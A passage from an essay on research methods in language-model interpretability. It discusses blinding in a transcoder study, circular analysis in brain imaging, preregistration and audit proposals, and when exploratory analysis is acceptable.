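Researchers can also prevent some bias by hiding information from themselves. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) did this in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* to test a new tool, the transcoder, which is similar to an SAE but learns to imitate what one of the network's layers computes. They wanted to know whether the connections between transcoder features reveal what a feature stands for. They did not first read the passages that activated a feature, because they might then have looked only for connections that fitted their impression of it.

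They therefore chose nine features at random and did not let themselves read the text of any prompt. They could refer to prompts by number, trace which earlier features contributed to an activation, and look up which vocabulary words would most activate those earlier features. For one feature, this turned up semicolons, years, surnames and opening brackets. They guessed that it responds to semicolons in academic citations, and the passages confirmed this.

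They counted five of the nine guesses as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. In one failure, they guessed that a feature responded to biology as a subject of study, but it also responded to chemistry, psychology and economics. One success was the guess that a feature would be largely uninterpretable.

The failures make the report more credible, since a researcher who had seen the passages first could have found a reason for each. But if seven of the nine guesses count as at least mostly right, the 95% interval for the method's success rate runs from 40% to 97%. The researchers also graded their own guesses, and they checked them against the strongest activations, so the test cannot show whether a label fits the weaker ones.

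Blinding can also make a comparison fairer. Dunefsky and colleagues mixed 50 transcoder features with 50 SAE features and rated each one without knowing which kind it was. They rated 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features as interpretable. This difference is too small to show that either kind is better, but the blinding rules out a preference for their own method as its cause.

### What changed in brain imaging

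Researchers now often explain in their papers why an analysis is not circular. *A Neural Mechanism in the Human Orbitofrontal Cortex for Preferring High-Fat Foods* redefined its regions 22 times, each time leaving out one participant. It states that the researchers chose the regions while designing the study but did not preregister them. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* used both leave-one-subject-out regions and regions from an atlas and an earlier meta-analysis, and included maps of how the regions differed between participants. Courses teach these methods too. Slides by Jahn (2022) present atlases, coordinates from other studies and cross-validation as alternatives to biased regions, and recommend preregistration and power analysis to deal with small samples.

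Some journals also offer registered reports. They accept a paper based on its planned methods, before anyone knows the results, and publish it whether or not the effect is significant.

The criticism did not end circular analysis, which Makin and Orban de Xivry included in their 2019 list of common mistakes. According to *"Voodoo" Science in Neuroimaging*, a history of the controversy, a 2010 question-and-answer article meant to clarify the matter had little impact. Studies that avoid circularity show that the remedies are practical, but only repeating the survey of papers from 2008 could show how many researchers use them.

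### Preregistration and audits in interpretability

Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want interpretability researchers to develop shared standards. Their main example is two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the mechanism behind one behaviour. A third study found that both were partly right but that their methods made them impossible to compare. Lan and colleagues propose an online platform for replications, criticism and negative results, which the community would use to derive guidelines. Their first suggestions include testing on held-out distributions, using random samples instead of chosen examples, and checking that a method fails on null baselines. An audit would also record whether a hypothesis was preregistered or formed after the results were known.

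They expect the objection that standards could discourage new ideas, and answer that guidelines should be minimal, open to revision and never a definitive checklist. They compare their plan to the minimum reporting rules for gene-expression experiments. The plan is still a proposal, and the platform would depend on researchers doing unpaid checking for little credit.

Some researchers have started to preregister. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) labels every analysis as preregistered, exploratory, a pilot, or one with a decision rule written in advance. One gain was 6.4 percentage points, below the preregistered minimum of 8.25, and the paper lists it as unclear. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) lists the outcome of every preregistered prediction, including those that failed. Mahale published the plan for the multiverse study of circuits in advance, drafted an abstract for each outcome,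 and logged each deviation and whether it was decided before or after the result.

Preregistration prevents researchers from choosing an analysis because of its result, but the analysis they choose in advance can still be misleading. In Mahale's study, the planned comparison pooled circuits of all sizes, and statements based on real circuits disagreed more often than those based on random ones. Among circuits of equal size, the statements based on real circuits disagreed less often.

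Preregistration is harder to enforce in network interpretability than in brain imaging. A brain imaging team that registers its plan before scanning cannot have seen the data. With a public model, a researcher can run the whole test in minutes and register the plan afterwards. Having someone else write the test prompts after the researcher has committed to the claim would be a stronger guarantee.

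### When to explore freely

Lan and colleagues accept that interpretability benefited from starting without rules, because nobody knew which methods would work. If researchers had to register every hypothesis before looking at a network, they would miss whatever they had not thought of. A researcher would be unlikely to predict the neuron that promotes "John" in unrelated texts or the clue in Neuronpedia's marked words.

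Exploration does little harm if researchers say that it is exploratory and others test the result before relying on it. Most claims about public language models take little effort to test. Imaging studies often have too few participants to set half of them aside, but an interpretability researcher can often write or collect another thousand prompts within a day. It is therefore reasonable to let researchers search without restriction and to expect a test on new data before anyone presents a label or circuit as established.

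Because new prompts are easy to generate, researchers can also keep testing candidates on fresh ones until one passes by chance. Held-out data prevent selection from biasing each test, but they don't correct for running many tests, so researchers should report how many candidates they tested.

For some questions, new data are expensive or do not exist. Human experts may have to label each text, or the behaviour may be too rare to produce on demand. If a claim covers only the 100 two-digit endings of a year, a researcher can test them all, but no others are left to use as new data. To support a claim about language models in general, a researcher has to test other networks, and training another large model costs far more than scanning another person.
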